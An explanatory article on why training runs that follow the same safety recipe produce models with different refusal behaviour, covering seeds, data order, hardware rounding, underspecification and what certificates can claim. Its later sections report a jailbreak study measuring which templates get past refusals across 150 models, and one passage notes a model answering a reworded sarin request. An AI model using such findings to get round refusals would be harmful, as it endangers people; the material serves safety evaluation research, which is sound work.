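# Outcome variance across training runs that follow the same safety recipe

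## Safety recipes, training runs and what a certificate would claim

A safety recipe is the written procedure a developer follows to try to make an AI model safe during training. It specifies the training data, the methods and their settings, and the order of the stages. A developer who follows the same recipe twice will not get the same model, because chance enters the training at several points. The two models can differ in which harmful requests they refuse, and both can have the same flaw if the recipe never removes it. Proof that a developer followed a good recipe is therefore not proof that the resulting model is safe, so regulators, customers and foreign governments that want assurance about an AI system have to decide what a certificate should cover.

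### How developers make a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, which start out random. During training, a program feeds the model a small batch of examples, measures how far the output is from the target, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this with further batches for thousands or millions of steps.

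In pretraining, the long first stage, the target is the next token of some real text. If the model gave that token probability p, the error is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p shrinks. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe this process in *Olmo 3* for two open models of 7 and 32 billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. They pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on a further 100 billion chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge. The result is a base model, which continues text of any kind, including harmful text, and has no settled habit of declining requests.

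Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which continues the next-token training on sample conversations. The next stage is preference optimization, in which people or another AI model compare answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a separate network, the reward model, to predict these judgements, then adjust the language model to make answers with a high predicted reward more probable. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains this method in plain terms. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Some developers finish with reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check answers and reward only correct ones.

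Safety data can enter at any of these points. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists filtering pretraining text, including sample refusals in fine-tuning, and using a second reward model for safety alone. With two reward models, the developer has to combine the helpfulness and safety scores, R = αR<sub>helpful</sub> + (1 − α)R<sub>safety</sub>, where α is typically between 0.6 and 0.8. If safety has too much weight, the model refuses harmless questions, such as those about historical violence.

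*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports the data proportions for a complete post-training recipe applied to Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. Of the 939,344 prompts used in supervised fine-tuning, 110,983 (about 12 percent) concerned safety or other requests the model should refuse. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 93.1 on six safety benchmarks after that stage, 87.2 after preference optimization, and 85.5 after the final reinforcement learning stage, which rewarded mathematics and exact instruction-following. The decline began during preference optimization, when the data still included tens of thousands of safety prompts, so a lack of safety data does not fully explain it. The final model's safety also depends on the rest of the recipe and the order of its stages.

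Frontier developers also treat safety training as a separate component. For its July 2026 system card on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic tested both a "helpful-only" version and the fully trained model on harmful influence campaigns. The fully trained model refused the tasks, and the helpful-only version fell well short of running such a campaign by itself.

### Recipe, run, checkpoint, seed

Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, define a recipe as everything that determines the outcome of training except the random draw. This includes the base model, the data, the procedure and its settings, the software, and a policy on which sources of chance may vary. Published recipes can come close to this level of detail. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study that repeats part of the training of Olmo 3's predecessor, lists the starting weights, 576 data files,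 the number that fixes their order, and the exact versions of the post-training datasets. The safety recipe in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) specifies the learning rate (the size of the steps by which training moves the weights) and commits the researchers to reporting the last model of the run, whatever its score on validation data. A few developers publish nearly everything. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), for example, accompanies a release of weights, settings and data mixtures from every major stage.

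A training run is one execution of a recipe from start to finish, and it produces one final model. During the run, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights. *OLMo* (2024) describes a release with more than 500 checkpoints, one for every 1,000 steps. Choi and colleagues treat the final checkpoint as a statistical sample and write h ~ R, where R is the recipe and h is the model that a run of it produces.

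Much of the randomness in a training run comes from a single number, the seed. A computer generates its "random" numbers by a formula that starts from the seed, so the same seed gives the same sequence. In pretraining, the seed commonly sets both the starting weights and the data order, which is the order in which the model sees examples. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) put 75 pretrained models through the same safety training twice each. Because the weights already exist in post-training, they used the post-training seed only to set the data order. Even a recipe that specifies its seed does not quite determine one model, because graphics processors do not repeat long calculations exactly.

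Model development involves more than running one recipe once. For one stage of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues did two runs in parallel and merged the results, and they repeated each post-training stage several times with different settings. Their 32-billion-weight reasoning model took about 56 days to produce on 1,024 processors. Anyone who certifies a process like this has to decide whether the developer's choices among intermediate models are part of the recipe.

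### The three claims

A certificate could make a recipe claim, that this model came from this recipe. This claim is about a past event, and recipe attestation gives outsiders evidence they can check. A certificate could instead make a reliability claim, that runs of this recipe seldom produce an unsafe model. This claim covers all the models the recipe could produce, most of which nobody will ever train. In other industries, manufacturers call gathering evidence for this kind of claim beforehand process validation. A certificate could also make a model claim, that this particular model is safe. The usual evidence is an acceptance test, with a pass mark that each finished model must meet before release.

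Choi and colleagues put the reliability claim in exact form:

Pr<sub>h~R</sub>[S(h) < τ] ≤ ε

Here S(h) is the score of model h on a chosen test, τ is the pass mark, or bar, and ε is the largest share of failed runs that the user will accept. The recipe doesn't specify τ or ε, so somebody has to choose them.

*ufakzeka-1* (2026) describes a Turkish language model with 151 million weights. Its developers ran their released recipe with three seeds on identical data and put each model through a 50-trial check called the identity gate. The models failed 3, 9 and 18 trials. Part of any such spread is measurement noise, the variation in a score when someone tests the same model again, but noise alone would rarely explain the gap between 3 and 18 failures in 50 trials. Suppose a regulator had allowed at most ten failures. The recipe claim is true of all three models, so a certificate that the developer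 had followed the recipe would have had the same wording for the best and the worst. If "safe" means passing this check, the model claim is false of the model with 18 failures. The reliability claim looks poor, since one run in three was over the limit, though three runs are too few to say how poor.

A good model also doesn't show that its recipe is good, because the developer may have been lucky or may have made several models and kept the best. Choi and colleagues looked at the model cards (the documents that accompany published models) of 300 fine-tuned language models. They found two that presented the released model as the best of three seeds, and none that gave the rate at which runs fail. A recipe that goes wrong once in a hundred runs is reliable by most standards, but anyone who uses the model from the failed run still gets a bad model.

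Proof of the recipe claim supports a conclusion about a model's behaviour only when combined with evidence for the reliability claim. If the model is an ordinary draw from the recipe, and at most a share ε of draws miss the bar, then the model meets the bar with probability at least 1 − ε.

The two claims also have to concern exactly the same recipe. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base, a small text model, 59 times to detect false answers to questions, and no run fell below their threshold. When they applied the same procedure to dialogue data, 20 of 29 runs fell below it. They count a change of data as a new recipe, so a developer could truthfully certify "we followed the validated procedure" even if nobody had validated the recipe it used.

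A model can pass a safety test without being safe, because safety concerns its dispositions, its stable tendencies to act in certain ways in certain situations, whether or not a test has revealed them. Choi and colleagues warn that their verdicts are not safety certificates, because each verdict covers one pass mark on one set of test questions. The Turkish developers had built one of their refusal checks from the same template as their safety training data. When they tried new paraphrases, the model refused one wording of a question about how to make sarin, a nerve agent, but answered another.

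### Scattered and repeatable failure

A recipe fails in a scattered way when some of its runs give a bad model and others do not. The three Turkish models are one example. Another is a recipe that Choi and colleagues ran 59 times with a larger text model, RoBERTa-large. The average score was 0.884, but 12 runs fell below the bar of 0.70, several of them scoring near chance. Measures of harmful output can also vary between runs. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model scored 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness depending on the seed. The spread across models from one recipe is called between-run variance.

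A repeatable failure is a bad result that occurs in every run because of something the runs share, such as a gap in the safety data or an objective that rewards the wrong thing. One set of models can have both repeatable failures and failures that vary between runs. Chang and colleagues found that which jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) worked on a model depended heavily on its pretraining run, but the strongest jailbreak templates tended to work on all their models.

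Replication, the practice of running a recipe again and comparing the results, deals with these two patterns very differently. Suppose that a share β of runs gives a flawed model, and that the test reveals the flaw, where it exists, with probability q. After n independent runs the chance of having seen at least one failure is

1 − (1 − βq)<sup>n</sup>

If a failure appears in a fifth of runs (β = 0.2) and the test is perfect (q = 1), the chance of detecting it at least once is about 67 percent with five runs and 89 percent with ten. If every run shares a flaw (β = 1) that the test cannot detect (q = 0), the chance is zero for any number of runs. Agreement among ten such runs also looks like evidence of reliability, since a perfect recipe would show no spread either.

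When the test does cover a flaw that every run shares, the first run is usually enough to reveal it. Choi and colleagues adapted BERT-large to dialogue data, and 28 of 29 runs missed the threshold, so almost any single run would have revealed the problem. Repeating a run raises the chance of producing a bad model but doesn't make the test any better at recognising one. If the test misses a flaw that every copy has, only a better test or some way of looking inside the model can help find it.

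The remedies differ too. If failure is scattered, a developer can test each model and retrain when one fails, which takes 1/(1 − β) runs on average, or about 1.26 for the RoBERTa recipe. That average grows without limit as β approaches 1, so the developer then has to change the recipe.

### Why states might prefer to certify procedure

No government yet exchanges certificates of this kind. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz 2026: *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Neither has any means of enforcement or verification, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

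If states did want verification, a claim about the recipe would be attractive because two governments could agree on a procedure before either had trained anything. Sharing a model's weights is risky, since whoever holds a copy can run the model, search it for weaknesses and train it further, and no treaty can reliably take the copy back. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the difficulties of one country testing another's model. The testers must be sure they have the right model, the process must be secure for both sides, and the tests must be good enough to find what matters. Scher and Thiergart also discuss having a verifier re-run part of a declared workload in a data centre that all parties trust. This could let inspectors check a developer's account without taking the weights away, though they call such a facility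 "a tall order".

The gain in secrecy may be smaller than it first appears, because inspectors would need to see some of the developer's data mixtures and training methods, which are also valuable secrets. Cryptographic proofs could in principle reduce what a developer has to reveal, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that, as of early 2025, the leading kind still required an enormous amount of extra computation and did not conceal the model's architecture.

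## Why two runs of one recipe end in different models

Chance inputs make the weights of two training runs diverge, and training on the same data does not always remove the difference, because many sets of weights can fit the data equally well. Two runs can therefore get the same score on an ordinary test and still respond differently to a request unlike anything in the data.

### The chance inputs and what a seed fixes

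The first source of randomness is the starting weights of pretraining. Post-training mostly avoids this randomness, but any part that developers add, such as the output layer that turns a language model into a reward model, also starts with random weights.

The next source of variation is the data order, which the software sets when it shuffles the examples and splits them into batches. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained small models on several types of graphics processor and found that a shared seed fixed the starting weights and the data order, as long as the software version was the same.

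Some recipes also use dropout, which sets randomly chosen internal values of the network to zero at each training step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any one of them. A seed fixes dropout less reliably, because the same seed can give different random numbers on different types of processor. Srivastava and colleagues got identical numbers across processor types only when they drew up to 40,960 at a time. When they drew 40,961, an older type gave different numbers from the rest, because the software generates long lists in parallel. They solved the problem by drawing the numbers in shorter blocks.

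Reinforcement learning adds training data that the model writes itself. For each token of an answer, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose share of the probability range contains that number. Training then rewards or penalises the answers. Two runs with the same seed can soon be learning from different text, because the seed fixes the random numbers but not the model's probabilities. Suppose a token takes up the range from 0 to 0.6000 in one run and from 0 to 0.5999 in the other. If the draw is 0.59995, the software picks that token in the first run and a different one in the second, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

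The last input is rounding. Processors store numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of additions affects the sum. In an example from Srivastava and colleagues, adding 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 in that order with 32-bit numbers and then rounding to 16 bits gives 23.390625. Swapping the last two gives 23.375. A graphics processor splits each large calculation among thousands of parallel threads, and different types of processor split it differently. Delays in reading memory can also change which partial results arrive first.

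Fixing the random seed doesn't control rounding, which can vary with the order of operations. On a single type of processor, software settings can force a fixed order, and Srivastava and colleagues could then repeat a run exactly. The same seed and settings gave a different model on another type of processor, which is a problem for any inspector who wants to check a training run by replaying it.

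### Why data order matters

Changing the order of training examples can change the result, even with a single weight, x, and two training steps. Suppose example 1 has the loss (x − 1)²/2, which is lowest at x = 1, and example 2 has the loss 3(x + 1)²/2, which is lowest at x = −1. Their gradients, or slopes, are x − 1 and 3(x + 1). Each step subtracts the gradient times the step size, here 0.1, and x starts at 0. Training on example 1 first ends at x = −0.23, while training on example 2 first ends at x = −0.17.

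| Order | Gradient at the start | x after one step | Gradient there | x after two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1, then 2 | −1 | 0.1 | 3.3 | −0.23 |
| Example 2, then 1 | 3 | −0.3 | −1.3 | −0.17 |

The results differ because the first step moves x, so the second gradient is computed at a different point. Each order leaves x slightly closer to the minimum of the loss on its last example than the other order does.

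The general formula follows from the same reasoning. Let η be the step size, and let g<sub>1</sub>, g<sub>2</sub>, H<sub>1</sub> and H<sub>2</sub> be the gradients and second derivatives of the two losses at the starting point. A step on example 1 moves x by −ηg<sub>1</sub>. This changes the gradient of example 2 from g<sub>2</sub> to about g<sub>2</sub> − ηH<sub>2</sub>g<sub>1</sub>, because the second derivative is the rate at which a gradient changes. The two orders then give:

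Example 1, then 2: x − ηg<sub>1</sub> − ηg<sub>2</sub> + η²H<sub>2</sub>g<sub>1</sub>

Example 2, then 1: x − ηg<sub>1</sub> − ηg<sub>2</sub> + η²H<sub>1</sub>g<sub>2</sub>

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

η²(H<sub>2</sub>g<sub>1</sub> − H<sub>1</sub>g<sub>2</sub>)

With the numbers above, the formula gives 0.01 × (3 × (−1) − 1 × 3) = −0.06, which matches the gap between −0.23 and −0.17. It is exact here because both losses are quadratic. For other losses it is an approximation that improves as the step size shrinks. The formula has the same form in a real model, where each g is a list with one entry per weight and each H is a matrix. Halving the step size cuts the difference for one pair of steps to a quarter, but reshuffling a long training run reorders a very large number of pairs.

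### How much each input contributes

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compares the effects of starting weights and data order, the only random inputs in its runs. The researchers trained a 300-million-weight language model on 200 million tokens, five times for each condition. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two inputs had contributed independently, their variances would have added up and the last figure would have been about 0.0105. Five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, but changing either input alone seems to produce most of it. A recipe that fixed the starting weights but not the data order would probably remove little of the variance.

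Hardware affects the final model much less than data order does. Srivastava and colleagues compared models that differed in data order with models that differed in the type of processor, averaging over ten pairs. The distance between the models' weights (the square root of the summed squared differences) was 133.2 for data order and 1.1 for hardware, a ratio of about 120. The distance between their outputs was 5.3 for data order and 0.26 for hardware, a ratio of only about 20. They argue that a client who would accept a model trained on any random data order is unlikely to object to anything a dishonest trainer could achieve through rounding alone. That is reasonable for average behaviour, but less reassuring for a borderline request, where a small change in the probabilities could turn a refusal into an answer.

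### How small differences grow

Two runs can move closer together or further apart at every step. If two copies of a weight differ by a small amount d and both take a gradient step on the same loss, the gap becomes about (1 − ηH)d, where η is the learning rate and H is the second derivative of the loss. The gap shrinks when H is positive and ηH is below 2, and grows when H is negative.

The loss (x² − 1)² has a hilltop at 0 and two equally deep valleys, at 1 and −1. At the hilltop the second derivative H is −4, so with a step size of 0.1 the gap between two nearby runs grows by a factor of 1.4 per step. A run that starts at 0.01 ends at 1, and a run that starts at −0.01 ends at −1. Near the bottom of either valley H is 8, and each step shrinks the gap between two runs to a fifth of its size. A small nudge near the hilltop can therefore decide which valley a run ends in, but the same nudge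 has no lasting effect once the run has settled into a valley.

Researchers look for such valleys in real networks by mixing the weights of two trained models. If θ<sub>A</sub> and θ<sub>B</sub> are the two sets of weights, the mixture is θ(α) = (1 − α)θ<sub>A</sub> + αθ<sub>B</sub>, with α between 0 and 1. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the mixture's loss L exceeds the weighted average of the two models' own losses:

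max<sub>α</sub> [L(θ(α)) − (1 − α)L(θ<sub>A</sub>) − αL(θ<sub>B</sub>)]

In the example with two valleys, both models have zero loss but the halfway mixture, x = 0, has a loss of 1, so the barrier is 1. When the barrier is close to zero, the models are linearly connected, and researchers usually treat them as lying in the same basin.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained a small image classifier up to a chosen point, copied it, changed one copy slightly, and then trained both copies with the same data order and no other randomness. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to put a barrier between the finished models. The same small changes had far less effect when made only 0.5 percent of the way through training. Halfway through, only very large changes, about a tenth of the scale of the starting weights, affected the barrier. Raising the learning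 rate more slowly at the start of training and using a wider, shallower network made the runs more stable but did not remove the early sensitivity.

The hilltop picture is incomplete. It predicts that a small gap grows exponentially at first, but Kwok and colleagues found that neither the distance between the weights nor the barrier grew that way. They do not settle on a mechanism.

In ordinary training, the data order differs between runs throughout, which is a stronger disturbance than a single nudge. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, copied image classifiers at various points in training and trained the copies on different data orders and random image alterations. When they made the copies at the start, mixtures of the finished models did no better than random guessing, except for the smallest network. Later copies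 ended up linearly connected, starting 1.5 and 3 percent of the way through training for two networks on a small image dataset, and 16 and 20 percent for two networks on ImageNet, a much larger one. The results barely changed when every copy got a full-length run, so the later copies were not connected merely because they had less training left.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of language models trained with different seeds at successive checkpoints. After a short initial phase the models converged sharply, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again. Larger models came back together faster, and the smallest never did. The models agreed more on frequent words and function words such as "the" than on rare words and content words such as nouns and verbs. *Do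 Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) describes earlier work on the Pythia family of language models that found broadly stable training across repeated pretraining runs, with a few identifiable outliers.

### Path dependence in fine-tuning

Training is path independent if it reaches roughly the same result regardless of chance inputs, and path dependent if it does not. Fine-tuning looks like a good candidate for path independence because every run starts from the same pretrained weights. Fine-tuned image models usually end in the same loss basin.

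*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample in text models. It studied copies of BERT that differed only in the fine-tuning seed, which set the new output layer and the data order. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. "The cat was scared by the dog" follows from "The dog scared the cat", but "The dog was scared by the cat" does not, although it uses nearly the same words. The models scored about equally well on ordinary test questions, but split into groups on a test built to catch models that merely match words. Models within a group were linearly connected, while a barrier separated the groups into different basins. One group was sensitive to sentence structure, and the other relied on shared words.

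Longer training did not generally bring the groups together. On a related task, some runs near the boundary drifted towards the larger group, but those near the centre of either group became more firmly part of it. Juneja and colleagues suggest that developers might be able to tell early in a run which method the finished model will use.

It is unclear whether this applies to the large models behind current AI assistants. A blog post, *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, argues that it does. Fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa, a model like BERT but pretrained for much longer, do end up linearly connected. The post attributes the difference to BERT's pretraining having stopped well before the loss levelled off. Developers of the largest models usually go through their pretraining data only once, so the post predicts that those models will behave like BERT.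 The post took about two hours to write and includes no new experiments.

Kwok and colleagues found evidence against the simple version of this argument. They fine-tuned a version of BERT from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps, and on two of five tasks the last checkpoint gave the largest barriers. They saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned OLMo checkpoints on mathematics problems. Pretrained models were still far more stable than models with random weights, but more pretraining did not reliably increase stability.

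Some findings point towards stability in larger models. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found that larger models tolerate bigger random changes to their weights before performance collapses. But these models remained fragile in a few worst-case directions, and fine-tuning that aims to undo safety training moves close to those directions. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compares a post-training method that uses gradients with one that tries out random changes to the weights. Mixtures of the resulting models lost no significant accuracy, so the two methods had stayed in one basin.

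Models in the same basin are linearly connected, but they can still give different answers to individual questions. Large models fine-tuned with the same recipe can also differ in accuracy and in how often they follow the required format. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-weight model on Greek reasoning, identical except for the seed. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, more than the effect of any change to the data or recipe that the researchers tried, though with three runs the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points. The share of responses that left out the required answer line ranged from 3 to 41 percent. All three models reasoned in Greek every time, and at about the same length. Such comparisons are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive, as *Planted in Pretraining,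 Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes.

### Underspecification

In the Greek experiment, training settled one behaviour and left another to chance. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) explains how this happens in general. A training procedure is underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data, which is data of the same kind as the training data that developers set aside for testing. If those models behave differently on other inputs, neither training nor the ordinary test selects for the good ones, and arbitrary choices such as the seed determine which one the developer gets.

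The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is a model of an epidemic with two unknowns: the transmission rate β, and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. A transmission rate of 0.5 with 5 infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.3 per day, and so does a rate of 0.4 with 10 days, so both fit the early data equally well. The standard equations then predict that infections peak at about 23 percent of the population in the first case and about 40 percent in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, the result depended on the starting value of D, and some of the predicted peaks were orders of magnitude apart.

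More early data of the same kind would not help. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) describes the problem as a gap between the information in a dataset and the information that the desired behaviour requires. If every bird in a set of photographs appears in a natural setting and every car in a city, a model can label them all correctly from the background alone, and nothing in the data shows that this method is wrong. Teney and colleagues deliberately trained several models to use different features of the same images, and the models gave nearly identical answers to most ordinary questions.

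The same gap can exist in safety data. Suppose every example refusal in a recipe responds to a request that names a weapon. The rules "refuse dangerous requests" and "refuse requests that contain weapon names" would then fit the data equally well. Models from two runs might learn different rules, and a test made of similar requests would not reveal the difference.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a conflict between the training data and the intended use. If a shortcut improves the score on the training data, training favours it in every run, so the failure repeats. With underspecification, the shortcut is only one of several equally good solutions, so some runs learn it and others don't. To detect underspecification, they trained the same model repeatedly with small changes such as a new seed, confirmed that the ordinary scores were close, and then gave the models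 stress tests, which probe behaviour that the ordinary test leaves out.

In one case, 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, differed only in the seed. Their average accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the altered ones. Thirty copies of a larger classifier, pretrained on far more images, did much better on the altered images but still varied. With the contrast sharply reduced, their average accuracy was 46.2 percent and the standard deviation was 1.9 points, compared with 0.1 on ordinary photographs.

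D'Amour and colleagues also tested a 340-million-weight version of BERT for gender stereotypes. They pretrained it with five seeds and fine-tuned each result with 20 more, giving 100 models that rated how similar two sentences were in meaning. All 100 models' ratings correlated closely with human ratings (0.87 to 0.90). As a stress test, the researchers measured whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", did the same for many other occupations, and compared the results with the actual share of women in each occupation. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some models relied on gender much more heavily than others. Accuracy on the ordinary task was only weakly related to this correlation, and a model therefore did not need strong gender associations to do the task well.

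Pretraining and fine-tuning both contributed to the spread. Models from the same pretraining run tended to rely on gender to a similar degree, especially in a second task that required working out whom a pronoun referred to. Fine-tuning did not reliably erase differences left by pretraining. For ordinary task predictions, fine-tuning may contribute more than pretraining. Earlier work that Chang and colleagues cite found that changing the fine-tuning seed caused more disagreement between BERT models than changing the pretraining seed did.

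D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress-test result applies only to the checkpoint tested, and that claims about a training method need results from several seeds. Picking the run with the best ordinary score does not solve this problem, because that score poorly predicted results on most of their stress tests.

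## How much refusal behaviour varies between runs

Measuring how much refusal varies between runs requires training many assistants with the same safety recipe and testing them on the same harmful requests. Chang and colleagues did this across whole pretraining runs and believe they were the first to do so. The underspecification experiments don't measure this variation because their image classifiers and BERT models never learned to refuse requests.

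### Which jailbreaks work on which run

The experiment started from 75 published base models of 1 billion weights each, three for each of 25 pretraining datasets. Models trained on the same dataset differ only in pretraining seed. Each base model then went through the fine-tuning and preference optimization stages of the Tülu 3 recipe twice, with different post-training seeds, which produced 150 models.

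Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. The researchers took the prompts from public benchmarks and removed any that overlapped with the safety training data. WildGuard, a separate text classifier, labelled each answer as a refusal or not. A model's failure rate on a prompt is the share of its coherent answers that were not refusals.

To compare two models, the researchers correlated their failure rates across the prompts. If a<sub>i</sub> and b<sub>i</sub> are the failure rates of models a and b on prompt i, and ā and b̄ are the averages over all prompts, the Pearson correlation is

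r = Σ(a<sub>i</sub> − ā)(b<sub>i</sub> − b̄) / √[Σ(a<sub>i</sub> − ā)² × Σ(b<sub>i</sub> − b̄)²]

The correlation between two models' jailbreak success rates across prompts is close to 1 when the prompts that work unusually well on one model also work unusually well on the other, and close to 0 when the two sets of rates are unrelated. It doesn't depend on how often each model fails overall, so a model that fails exactly 5 points more often than another on every prompt still has a correlation of 1 with it.

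Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a failure rate. If a model complies with a prompt half the time, the estimate has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so even two identical models would correlate below 1. Chang and colleagues removed this measurement noise with a correction that Charles Spearman published in 1904. They split each model's answers into odd-numbered and even-numbered ones and correlated the failure rates from the two halves. If that correlation is h, the reliability of the full set of 20 answers is ρ = 2h/(1 + h), and the corrected correlation between two models is

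r / √(ρ<sub>a</sub>ρ<sub>b</sub>)

In one group of twelve models trained on the same dataset, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.953. The correlation between models built on the same base was 0.930, or 0.984 after correcting for reliability. Between models from different pretraining runs, it was 0.767, or 0.811 after the same correction.

The averages over all 25 datasets came out almost the same:

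| What the two models share | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run, with different post-training seeds | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining dataset, with different pretraining seeds | 0.811 |
| Only the safety training, with different datasets | 0.779 |

The squared correlation between two models' failure rates is the share of the variation in one model's rates that a straight-line prediction from the other's would explain. That share is about 97 percent for two models built on the same base, 66 percent for models from two pretraining runs on the same data, and 61 percent for models from runs on different data. Changing the pretraining run reduced agreement much more than also changing the data did, and the three correlations had the same order for every dataset. Replacing the safety data in fine-tuning with other public safety data barely changed the drop in correlation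 between runs (0.178 against 0.175).

The small effect of data may be partly due to the datasets used. All 25 come from general web text and similar sources that differ in origin, filtering and mixture, and none was built to teach a model about harm.

Any two models will agree to some extent, because nearly all models refuse the bluntest requests and nearly all fail on the strongest jailbreak templates. Chang and colleagues could remove this shared part on one benchmark because its 1,212 prompts combine 300 harmful requests with 91 templates. For each model, they estimated how strong each template was and how hard each request was to refuse, then subtracted both. On these prompts, the gap between the correlation of models that share a base and that of models from different pretraining runs then grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Much of a pretraining run's effect is therefore on which particular combinations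 of request and template get through.

Test results from one model may not hold for the next. The template that worked best on one model was also the best on a model with the same base in 67 percent of pairs, but it was the best on a model from another run on the same data in only 27 percent. When one template led another by 10 to 20 points on the first model, the order reversed on the other run's model about a quarter of the time.

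The models still share most of their weaknesses. The 10 percent of prompts that worked best against one model worked 93 percent as often against a model from another run. Jailbreaks developed on one run would therefore work almost as well on another, but a tester looking for each model's single worst template would have to search again.

### Repeating a run with the same seed

Specifying the pretraining seed in a recipe does very little to reduce variation between runs. Chang and colleagues repeated one of the published pretraining runs twice with its original seed, after checking that the starting weights matched the original exactly, and gave the new base models the same safety training. The models from the original run and its two repeats had an average correlation of 0.844 with one another, compared with 0.814 for three runs with different seeds on the same data and 0.985 for models that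 shared a base.

The likely cause is unpredictable rounding in the processors. In a separate test, runs with the same seed and settings differed by two or three parts in a million after the first step and by about 2 percent after 100 steps. At the end of pretraining, the first rerun's weights were 94 percent as far from the original's as the weights of a run with a different seed were.

Srivastava and colleagues found that changing the hardware moved the weights of small models less than a hundredth as much as changing the data order did. This does not hold for a full pretraining run of a language model with a billion weights. Sharing only the starting weights or only the data order also had no detectable benefit in Chang and colleagues' runs, with correlations of 0.822 in each case and 0.823 for runs that shared neither.

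Safety training was far more repeatable. The researchers retrained twelve models from the same bases with the same post-training seeds, changing only how the software divided the fine-tuning work among processors. The old and new versions had a corrected correlation of 0.9999. Specifying a particular base model in a recipe therefore determines the pattern of successful jailbreaks much more tightly than specifying only a pretraining seed.

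### How often a model fails

A regulator with a pass mark will usually look at the overall failure rate. Chang and colleagues averaged each model's failure rates over all the prompts and split the variance of that average between the three things that differed:

| Source of variation | Share of variance | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining dataset | 49 percent | 12 to 70 |
| Pretraining run | 32 percent | 16 to 59 |
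| Post-training seed | 19 percent | 11 to 37 |

Data matters much more here than it did for the pattern of jailbreaks, although the intervals are too wide to rank the sources of variance with confidence. Anyone who certifies a recipe has already fixed the dataset, so the remaining variation comes from the other two rows, which total 51 points. Pretraining runs account for 32 of those points, or about 63 percent. A developer who checks a recipe by repeating only the safety training, which is far cheaper, would therefore see only about 37 percent of the variance between runs.

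According to WildGuard's labels, a single model's failure rate was typically 3.44 percentage points away from the average for its dataset. If the spread is roughly bell-shaped, two models made by the same recipe would differ by more than 5 points about three times in ten. Because of this variation, comparing two datasets using one model from each gave the opposite order from using all six models per dataset in 23.4 percent of cases.

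Models on one base can have different failure rates despite their near-perfect correlation, because the Pearson correlation ignores a shift that affects every prompt. In a side experiment, Chang and colleagues ran preference optimization from a single fine-tuned model with three seeds. The models refused 52.9, 46.6 and 48.1 percent of the prompts in the WildJailbreak benchmark. Repeating the first run with the same seed gave 52.8 percent, so measurement noise explains little of the difference. With a pass mark of 50 percent, only the first model would have passed.

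WildGuard counted many refusals as compliance, which weakens all these figures. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of answers by hand and judged 29.7 percent to be failures, compared with WildGuard's 54.9 percent. Correcting for this lowered the average failure rate from 52.8 to 27.8 percent but barely changed the variance shares, which had been 51, 31 and 18 percent.

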